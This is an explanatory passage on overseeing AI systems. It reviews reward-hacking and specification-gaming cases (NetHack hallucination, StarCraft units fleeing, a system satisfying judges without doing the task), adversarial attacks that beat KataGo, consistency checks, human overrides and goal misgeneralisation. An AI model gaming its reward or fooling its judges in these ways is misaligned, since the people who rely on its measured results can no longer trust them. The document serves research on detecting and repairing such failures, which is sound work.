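Pan and colleagues tested how a system's ability affects the damage from a faulty objective. They wrote nine faulty reward functions for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They mainly varied neural network size, but also tried longer training, finer control over actions and better observations. With five of the nine reward functions, the true reward fell as the systems became more capable. In four of those five, the drop coincided with a sudden change in behaviour.

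In one traffic simulation, a car had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller neural networks merged the car, slightly slowing the cars behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway never had to brake. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because people were stuck on the ramp. An operator who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little warning that larger ones would do this.

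Pan and colleagues also found that the written and true rewards were positively correlated in most of their settings, even where hacking occurred. A good correlation in past data is therefore weak evidence that a measure is safe to maximise.

Pan and colleagues deliberately chose faulty reward functions, so their result of five out of nine is not an estimate of how often designers go wrong. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues later sampled more widely in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), generating many small environments, each with a random true reward and a series of proxies increasingly distant from it. As they optimised the proxy harder, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Random rewards are not designers' best attempts either, but the result shows that the pattern is common, though not universal.

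A newer example comes from *NetHack*, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters. Klissarov and colleagues trained a program to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down, and gave it extra reward for whatever a language model rated as progress. According to Dharna and colleagues, it succeeded 40% of the time, far better than expected. The researchers then looked at its play and found that it never left the first level. It ate a yellow mold that made it hallucinate, so that monsters looked like other characters, and waited until one looked like the Oracle. This worked because the reward function checked only what was on the screen. Earlier algorithms had never found this trick, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored better. An operator who upgrades a system therefore can't assume that an old objective is still safe.

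### Three errors and their repairs

*AI Finds A Way* also describes how people noticed such errors and what they did about them. In one case, researchers trained networks to control small armies in the strategy game *StarCraft II* and rewarded the networks for winning battles. The rewards rose, and the team thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the soldiers were running out of the area the networks controlled, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought competently. The researchers changed the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

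The second case is a program that Whidden trained to play *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, he rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had seen before. It quickly left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and people kept producing new screens. The cause was obvious once Whidden looked at where the program was stuck. He raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the program began to explore the rest of the map.

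The third case comes from the work of Degrave and colleagues on the TCV tokamak. They wanted a stable plasma, and an early controller produced one, but it used coils that served another purpose and put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, which the reward function did not account for. The physicists who worked with the tokamak recognised the danger and asked the team not to use that strategy again, so the team removed those coils from the action space and retrained the controller. Limiting the actions was enough because the harm came from using particular coils. It would not have helped with *Pokémon*, where every button press was legitimate.

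Anyone watching could see the errors in the two games, but only people who knew the machine could see the one in the tokamak. The collection can't show how common such errors are, because Dharna and colleagues chose surprising cases and couldn't include errors that nobody noticed.

### What the operator sees

A rising reward reassured the *StarCraft* team, and it can reassure the operator of a working system in much the same way. The dashboard often shows the measure that the system maximises, and that measure improves whether the system is doing its job or exploiting an error. In the video site example, an operator who sees only the written objective sees steady progress all the way to 100 slots, and so has no reason to use the off switch, even though it works.

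To find the error, someone has to look at outcomes that the objective leaves out. A traffic authority whose system is rewarded for average speed could time a sample of journeys from door to door. But designers often use a proxy because the real outcome is hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that advertising revenue is easy to measure, diversity costly, and community well-being extremely difficult.

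Asking people to judge the results directly works only if they can see enough to judge well. *AI Finds A Way* describes a system that learned to satisfy its human judges without doing the task, and the developers had to give the judges better information.

Pan and colleagues tried to automate the check by comparing a system's actions with those of a trusted system of moderate ability. Each of the detectors they reported scored below 60% on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score 50% and a perfect detector 100%. Unusual actions are also a poor sign of error in a superhuman system. In 2016 AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, played a brilliant move so strange that Go players at first thought its human operator had made a mistake.

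### Stopping, rewriting and retraining

To correct a narrow system's objective, an operator usually stops it, rewrites the reward function and retrains the system. This takes little time or effort when the system trains in a good simulator and errors show up quickly. The *Pokémon* repair required changing one number and training again. Even for the tokamak, retraining usually took only a few days.

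Retraining does much more harm if the system has to learn from the real world. When a pricing program learns from actual customers, for example, its new mistakes affect those customers. Stopping a system is also harmful when people depend on it. A patient whose insulin controller is switched off still needs insulin, so a safe alternative has to be ready. Retraining also doesn't undo earlier damage, such as the box stuck in the corner or a broken coil.

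The new objective may also have errors. Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a penalty for leaving it. Later, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls. Each round of repairs was easier in a simulator than it would have been in a hospital or a city.

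Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, suspect that the usual cycle of editing and retraining is slow and depends on expertise that many operators lack. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction:

repaired reward = written reward + g.

In each round, the method trains a policy on the current reward. A person compares examples of this policy's behaviour with examples from a safe reference policy and says which are better. The method then adjusts g, mainly by lowering the reward for the behaviour the person rejected. On tests based on those of Pan and colleagues, this worked better than learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer comparisons. However, these experiments used a formula instead of a person to judge the examples, so they don't show whether real judges would notice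 the errors.

### Partial remedies

An operator can include several measures in the objective. If the video site's objective included variety with the right weight, the program would stop at the even split. But each added measure protects only what it measures, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result still applies to anything left out. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a policy against a whole set of plausible reward functions, which protects against errors within that set. An operator can also keep a measure out of the objective and use it as an independent check, but it stops being independent once the system is trained to maximise it.

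An operator can also stop optimising before the true reward starts to fall, but the written objective doesn't show when that will happen. Karwowski and colleagues treat the written and true rewards as two directions and measure the angle between them, which is zero if they rank all policies identically. If the designers can put an upper limit on that angle, the method stops training in time to guarantee that the true reward never falls. However, it may stop too soon. In the roughly four-fifths of their experiments where no fall occurred, stopping early could only have reduced the true reward.

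Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest revising the objective at regular intervals to cover whatever people currently value most at the margin. At the video site, another slot for revenue is worth about 0.16 at the start, and another for variety about 0.05, so pursuing revenue makes sense. At the even split, both are worth 0.07, and the operator should stop pursuing it. This approach is guaranteed to help only if the system wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can review it.

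Designers can also penalise side effects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, a system can't do harm if it holds constant every feature the objective omits and the objective values the rest correctly. But holding features constant is hard when nobody has listed them. A general penalty needs a baseline for comparison, and Leike and colleagues explain why the obvious one, what would have happened if the system had done nothing, can backfire. If a robot waters plants that would otherwise have died, their survival counts as a side effect. The robot may then score best by letting them die once it has collected its reward. Using the starting state as the baseline avoids this. In the box-pushing task, penalising irreversible changes would be enough, but in other tasks an irreversible change is the purpose, such as demolishing a wall.

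The most fundamental change is to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designers wanted. Leike and colleagues discuss one such method, inverse reward design, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. It assumes that the designers wrote the reward with particular training environments in mind. If none of those environments contained a box, the reward may lack a penalty for trapping one only because the designers never considered it. A system that reasons this way avoids pushing the box into a corner, or asks first.

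Such a system no longer has a fully fixed objective. When Leike and colleagues wrote about the method, it had shown promise only on toy problems. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it assumes the written reward already produces nearly optimal behaviour. The method can therefore help with a box that first appears after training, but not with the boat race, where the boat learns the wrong behaviour from the written reward during training.

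## Can people oversee decisions they could not make themselves?

In 2016, AlphaGo played a match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Players at first suspected that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was an operator's mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Go players learn from an early age to use this move only on the third or fourth line. Marc Lanctot, a DeepMind researcher, told Dharna and colleagues that he watched the game in London, where a colleague was explaining the moves to the office. The colleague stopped to try to work out the reason for this one, and for the next hour or two the people in the room were unsure where the game was going.

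A supervisor who vetoed every move that no expert would play would have vetoed AlphaGo's move 37, while one who waited for the result would have let AlphaGo win. Checking a decision takes someone who can judge it, but checking a result may take much less skill. Any club player can count the score at the end of a game of Go, but the score doesn't show which of AlphaGo's moves were good.

### When a simple program can check the result

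AlphaProof, a theorem prover from Google DeepMind, is close to the best case for human oversight. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Anyone who trusts the kernel can trust the proof without understanding it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. It may fail many times before it finds a proof, but the failures do no harm because the kernel rejects them.

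The kernel can't check whether AlphaProof has proved the right statement. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, but the Lean version leaves out the condition that p itself is prime. That version is trivial to prove, because subtracting 2 from any large prime gives a suitable p. The kernel will accept the proof, and a prover rewarded for accepted proofs will get the full reward. This is a specification error like those in the previous section, but it is unusually easy to find, because a person only has to read the statement, not the proof. For the Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand.

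Few tasks have anything like a kernel. The result may come late, as with a forecast of next year's sales, or be impossible to compare with the alternative. A firm that charges €10 today never sees what it would have sold today at €9. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect will reoffend, which nobody can verify if the suspect is in jail. In such cases the operator may be unable to check either the decision or the result, and often relies on the system's record of good performance instead.

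### Beating a superhuman program

Researchers have tested how much such a record is worth by studying KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did. Before each move, KataGo uses a neural network to search through possible continuations. Each step of the search is called a visit, and more visits generally mean stronger play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimate that the version they studied was superhuman above 128 visits per move.

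Researchers trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use the copy's network to evaluate any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. It started with random play and played stronger versions of KataGo as it improved.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early. The scoring rules gave KataGo no points for areas where the adversary still had stones, so the adversary won when both players passed. After KataGo's last move in these games, its network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of them.

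Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while this could still change the result. The first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, a new adversary found a different weakness, which also worked against the original version:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
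| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, and it may need even more search than that. The researchers took five positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake at a million visits and gave it a billion. It chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary builds a small group of stones that looks dead and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of its own stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it, which wins the game. For most of the game, KataGo's network puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could still have saved the ring just before move 189 with a move that someone who had played for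 a few months might have found.

The adversary beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it plays Go at a novice's level. It played over 2,300 games against people on a public server and ranked at around 17 kyu, and a novice among the researchers beat it.

Another of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the ring strategy without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo that his team had not set up. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would beat any opponent. Others have since used the strategy against several other leading Go programs.

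KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals trained with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. An operator who relied on expert users to report problems would have heard nothing about these weaknesses for years, and the program's own estimate of its chances would have stayed high until it was too late to save the game.

### Three attempts at a defence

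Ring-shaped groups are easy to describe, and a person can quickly teach a beginner to defend them. Tseng, McLean and colleagues therefore expected Go to be a promising place to fix this kind of weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), they tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each.

Since December 2022, KataGo's developer had been starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions with rings of stones. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that a new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. The developer then added positions from the new attacks to the training, and Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary.

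For the second defence, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a Go program that used a transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise. A transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

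| Defence | New adversary's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three adversaries in the table won with variations on the ring. To a person, the variations are minor and no harder to defend against, but training KataGo against one did not reliably prepare it for the next. KataGo also had an unrelated weakness, in which it needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. An adversary exploiting this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits.

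The defences gave some protection. One adversary trained from an early starting point won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack also took little computing, which might be enough for an operator whose opponents never adapt. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding each new attack took far more computing than defending against it.

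In August 2026, KataGo's main training run began to use transformers, which its training site describes as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The site's announcements don't report any tests of the new networks against trained adversaries. The 2024 experiment gives no reason to expect that using a transformer alone removes the weakness, although the transformer it tested was a weaker player than KataGo's new ones.

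Two events in 2026 show how much a system's ordinary strength can differ from its resistance to attack. In July, the South Korean champion Shin Jin-seo won a three-game match against KataGo, which PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* presented as a first. He won by playing well, but according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, he received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

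A month later Ke Jie, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, said that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be hopeless, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, also quotes him as saying he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known this. These were remarks in a livestream, not test results, but his claim about current programs agrees with Pelrine's games. One of the best players alive needed a head start to beat KataGo in ordinary play, while someone who knew about the rings could give such a program a much larger head start and still win.

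Average strength is therefore a poor guide to the worst case. The worst case matters more when an opponent is looking for it. A competitor may search for situations that a pricing program handles badly, while a program that controls a plasma has no such opponent.

### Checks that need no better judge

An operator who can't tell whether a single decision is right may still be able to tell that two decisions can't both be right. If a program gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it can't consistently give the team a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. Fluri and colleagues turn this into a general test. They look for a relation P between inputs that guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers, and then check whether the system's answers f(x) respect it:

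P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

A single violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, although not which one.

"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program that scores each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. An amateur can verify several of the consistency rules that these scores should follow. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change who is winning. Rotating the board shouldn't either, if there are no pawns and neither player can castle.

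| Change to the position | Positions tested | Score changed by more than 0.1 | Score changed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Exchange the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but they occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After Black played it, the estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When the researchers replaced random sampling with an algorithm that searched for contradictions, they found up to nine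 times as many.

The same approach works where the results of a decision never become visible. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a general model, to make bail decisions, and adding crimes to a suspect's record sometimes made the model more likely to grant bail. People can see that something is wrong without knowing the right decision.

Passing a consistency test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because a system can be consistently wrong. KataGo would probably misjudge a ring of stones just as badly on a rotated board. Wang and colleagues exposed the error with a different comparison. They changed the colour of one or two stones so that the ring was no longer complete, while the score, the safety of every group and the best next move stayed almost the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. But the researchers tried that change because they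 already knew that KataGo misjudged rings.

### Games with known answers

In a few small games, a computer can calculate the best move in every position, so moves can be checked against a perfect standard, which isn't possible in Go. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, used AlphaZero's method to train programs on two of these games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the poisoned corner loses.

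The Connect Four program played well but not perfectly. An exact solver agreed with 78.5% of its moves in 60 games, and every game contained at least one mistake, usually very early. In positions reached by random moves, agreement fell to 59%. The Chomp program played perfectly in sample games on square boards, but on a 10-by-11 board, the solver agreed with only 47% of the moves for which it had a best answer. Kong and colleagues didn't test the programs against people, so these results show strong play but don't prove it was superhuman.

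With the solver's answers as an extra training signal, the program now made no mistakes in 60 full games on the 10-by-11 board, but it still chose a best move in only 83% of random positions. An operator who had watched only full games would have thought it perfect. The Connect Four program also improved, but it still made a mistake in every game.

### Learning from the system

People could try to learn from a superhuman system instead of testing it from outside. Go players have done this informally, and Lanctot points to research showing that their play has improved under the influence of programs like AlphaGo. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to do it systematically with AlphaZero's chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

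They assumed that each concept AlphaZero uses corresponds to a direction in the space of its network's internal activity. For every concept, they solved an optimisation problem of the form

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to the constraints that define the concept.

Here v is the direction, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its components. Keeping that sum small favours a direction that uses few components, which removes irrelevant information. The constraints can describe a single position or a sequence of moves, because an idea in chess is often a plan.

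The researchers then kept only the concepts that passed two tests. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and a second AI without the concept had to do better at a related task after learning it. For each remaining concept, the researchers found chess positions that illustrated it and gave them as puzzles to four top grandmasters. In one puzzle, most players would capture on the side of the board where the fighting is, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup its pieces on the other side.

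The grandmasters solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves, and were then better at finding its choices. Their comments suggested that they understood and appreciated its plans. This is encouraging for oversight because it means the best people can learn some superhuman knowledge. But only four grandmasters took part, and the filters had already removed any concept that another AI couldn't learn. The test also counted agreement with AlphaZero as success, and a supervisor who learns to agree with a system may also learn its mistakes. For example, studying KataGo's usual moves wouldn't teach anyone to defend a ring.

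### Overruling a better system

A supervisor who makes more errors than a system can still improve its results by overruling it only in the kinds of cases she knows it handles badly. Suppose the system makes 50 errors in 1,000 decisions and she would make 150 working alone. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, every final decision is hers, so the errors triple. If she instead intervenes in only 20 such cases, where the system would get 15 wrong and she gets 2 wrong, the total falls to 37. Similarly, a beginner would ruin KataGo's game by choosing its ordinary moves, but could help it by watching only for endangered rings of stones.

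Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When people classified pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who were good at the task seem to have been better at knowing when to trust the AI.

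*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examines 15 firms that introduced a test for job applicants. New employees then stayed about 15% longer, but those hired by managers who often went against the test's recommendations left sooner. These managers may have valued qualities other than staying, though the researchers found little sign that their hires were better in other ways.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-abuse hotline whose software sometimes showed the wrong risk score because of a technical fault. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this without being better than the software at estimating risk in general, because they had their own information from the calls and case records. They also had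 time to consider it, which the operator of a fast system may not have.

Averages can also hide large differences between people. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied American judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, partly because they made good use of information it didn't have. A court that wanted to let only those judges overrule the algorithm would first have to identify them from their past decisions, but it can observe misconduct only among defendants who were released.

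## How does control change when a system leaves a closed environment?

Degrave and colleagues ran a neural network in a simulator before running it on the TCV tokamak. The network and its action space were the same in both places, but the designers had much more control in the simulator, where they could stop at any moment, see the exact shape of the plasma and restart after a failure. On the tokamak, they had to work out the shape from magnetic readings after the run, and a bad action could damage the machine. Controllability therefore depends on both the system and its environment. An operator can lose control when only the environment changes, as in Chin and colleagues' hypothetical example of a thermostat in a blizzard.

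Five questions about the environment matter most:

- Do the designers know its rules? If so, they can build an accurate simulator or shield before the system does anything real.
- Can people undo mistakes? If so, they can afford to find a system's faults by letting it fail.
- Do conditions stay the same? If not, last month's test results may no longer apply.
- Does the operator see what the system sees? If not, the operator may stop a good action or miss a bad one.
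- Can the system's actions reach the operator or the off switch? If so, training may favour actions that influence the people who are supposed to judge the system.

| | Go | Plasma control on TCV | Cooling a large building or data centre | Recommending articles or videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known rules? | Yes | Mostly, with some conditions that the simulator represents poorly | Partly | No |
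| Can people undo mistakes? | Yes, by starting a new game | They can start a new run, but can't undo damage to the machine | Usually within hours | Often not |
| Do conditions stay the same? | Yes, except for the opponent | They vary between runs, within ranges known from experiments | No: weather, demand and equipment all change | No, and the system causes some of the change |
| Does the operator see what the system sees? | Yes | Only afterwards, because the readings come too fast | Yes, but some sensors are wrong | Both see clicks, but neither sees what people think |
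| Can actions reach the operator or the switch? | No | No | Not in normal use | They can reach the users whose reactions the operator relies on |

A system can fail in unfamiliar conditions even when the rules and its goal stay the same. The Go program KataGo lost to opponents unlike any it had met in training because it misjudged the position, though it was still playing to win. A system can also keep its skill in new conditions but pursue the wrong goal.

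### The moved coin

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right, which is the only thing that earns a reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to collect a coin in many video game levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested it on levels with the coin in a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

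The reward function correctly gave 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else throughout. But "get the coin" and "go to the right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so training did not favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained on. Unlike in reward hacking, the score falls, so an operator who measures the reward in the new conditions may notice the failure.

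Even then, the score can be misleading. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin 59.1% of the time, but a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it 55.5% of the time, because the coin is often on the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

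Langosco and colleagues also investigated which wrong goal their agent had learned. They made the wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply going right. It went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to those values. An operator who used them to predict the agent's behaviour would have expected it to stop at the wall.

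In one test, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, though the designers might have thought the answer was obvious.

### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found another simple remedy. When the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level.

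Some tasks need more varied training than others. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In one kind, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, so going to the corner worked nearly as well as going to the cheese. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in two of the three kinds until about 10% of the training levels distinguished that goal from the right one. In the third kind, about 1% was enough.

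They also prove that training may not rule out the wrong goal when only a small share of levels separate it from the intended one. Suppose scores on each level range from 0 to 1, and 1% of the levels separate the two goals. A policy that fails completely on those levels but does as well as possible on the rest loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce that policy.

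Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy for goal misgeneralisation is a second program that looks for levels where the mouse has high regret, meaning a large gap between the best possible score and its own. If the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on those levels more often. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. In the corner maze, the practical versions worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. In the hardest maze, however, one version did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged the best possible score.

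The method needs a way to produce the unusual levels and a reward function that is correct in them. Both are easy to provide in a maze. But a designer can't simulate a situation they have never thought of, and a search that only rearranges known situations won't find it.

Armstrong and colleagues instead let their agent look at the new levels without receiving any reward. Their proprietary algorithm used these images to produce two possible goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. The agent got the coin 71.7% of the time when a person chose, and 65.4% when it pursued both goals without asking. Asking a person improved the agent but made its objective less fixed, because the objective now depended on the person's answer.

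### A plasma controller leaves the simulator

The policy that Degrave and colleagues trained in a simulator might likewise have relied on something that was true only there. To guard against this, they drew new values for the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution for each simulated plasma run, using ranges from past experiments. They didn't show these values to the controller, so it had to learn a policy that worked for all of them. They also added sensor noise and delays.

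Penalties during training taught the controller to avoid conditions that the simulator was known to model inaccurately. Training also discouraged coil currents near zero, because the real power supplies sometimes got stuck at zero when a current changed direction. The controller learned to raise the voltage when it reversed a current, and the coils no longer got stuck.

On the tokamak, a conventional controller formed the plasma and held it steady until the neural network took over at a set time, 0.0872 seconds into the main demonstration. Over the rest of the roughly one-second run, the typical error was 0.75 centimetres in the plasma's shape and 0.62 kiloamperes in its current. The researchers had considered 2 centimetres and 5 kiloamperes reasonable targets.

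Before the run, people chose the targets and tested that the network would always respond within the 50 microseconds available. The network then operated without human intervention, and people reconstructed the plasma's shape afterwards.

Degrave and colleagues don't guarantee that their controllers will avoid disruptions, in which the plasma suddenly becomes unstable and is lost. They advise adding a simpler fallback controller or an automatic interlock to any tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions. The same network could therefore be acceptable on a research machine that can withstand a failed run but need extra protection on one that can't.

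Later work made the approach more practical. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (Tracey, Michi and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that drawbacks, including persistent small errors and long training times, had limited the method's use. In simulation, its changes to the method improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% and cut the training time for new tasks to a third or less. Experiments on TCV supported these results. *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV* (Wang, Pau and colleagues, 2025) studies how to ramp a plasma down to a safe stop on the same machine.

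Researchers have also applied the method to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in California. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a controller that, like the one on TCV, works directly from raw magnetic readings. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to handle broken sensors by hiding a random 30% of the magnetic sensors in each training run. The controller copes with missing sensors without switching to a backup. Its shape error averaged 2.01 centimetres on an unfamiliar shape in simulation, and it also followed changing shapes on the real machine. Doing without backups makes the system simpler, but the operator depends more on training having covered the faults that actually occur.

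### Learning on the building itself

Cooling a building is much slower than controlling a plasma, but it can be harder to simulate. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes BCOOLER, a program that learned from real buildings while cooling them because its developers had no accurate simulator. They tested it on a university campus and on a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Its reward increased as the cooling plant used less energy.

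Every five minutes, BCOOLER read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as the temperature of the chilled water and which equipment to run. It made each choice in three steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 rules about permitted actions.
2. A group of neural networks predicted how each combination would affect energy use and 24 measured conditions, such as temperatures. BCOOLER discarded any combination that it predicted would push a condition past its limit.
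3. It usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty where the networks disagreed. Occasionally it tried something less certain in order to learn.

The rules about actions always held, but the limits on measured conditions were only as reliable as the predictions. The building's own control system also checked each action and could change it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, BCOOLER handed control back to the conventional rule-based controller whenever it had no safe action left.

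That sometimes happened because people had written the rules badly. The facility managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, leaving BCOOLER with nothing it was allowed to do. Others forbade actions that the conventional controller took routinely. The engineers found these errors by comparing the two controllers' decisions, then worked with Trane, the company that managed the building systems, to relax the rules.

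The engineers also kept BCOOLER, the learning program, from deciding how many chillers to run. They wrote a fixed rule for that choice and left the quicker adjustments to BCOOLER. Chillers, the machines that cool the water, must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so a bad choice has lasting effects.

The most instructive fault was in the training data. The conventional controller had nearly always used the same settings, so BCOOLER's networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and other conditions while ignoring the settings. Their predictions were accurate on past data but useless for choosing settings. The engineers discovered this by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. As in CoinRun, both the right lesson and a wrong one fit the past data, and only testing a change missing from that data revealed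 which one the system had learned.

Conditions kept changing as well. Dirt built up in the equipment between cleanings, and sensor readings drifted between recalibrations and jumped after each one. BCOOLER retrained every day to keep up, and the staff watched for faulty data that the automatic checks missed.

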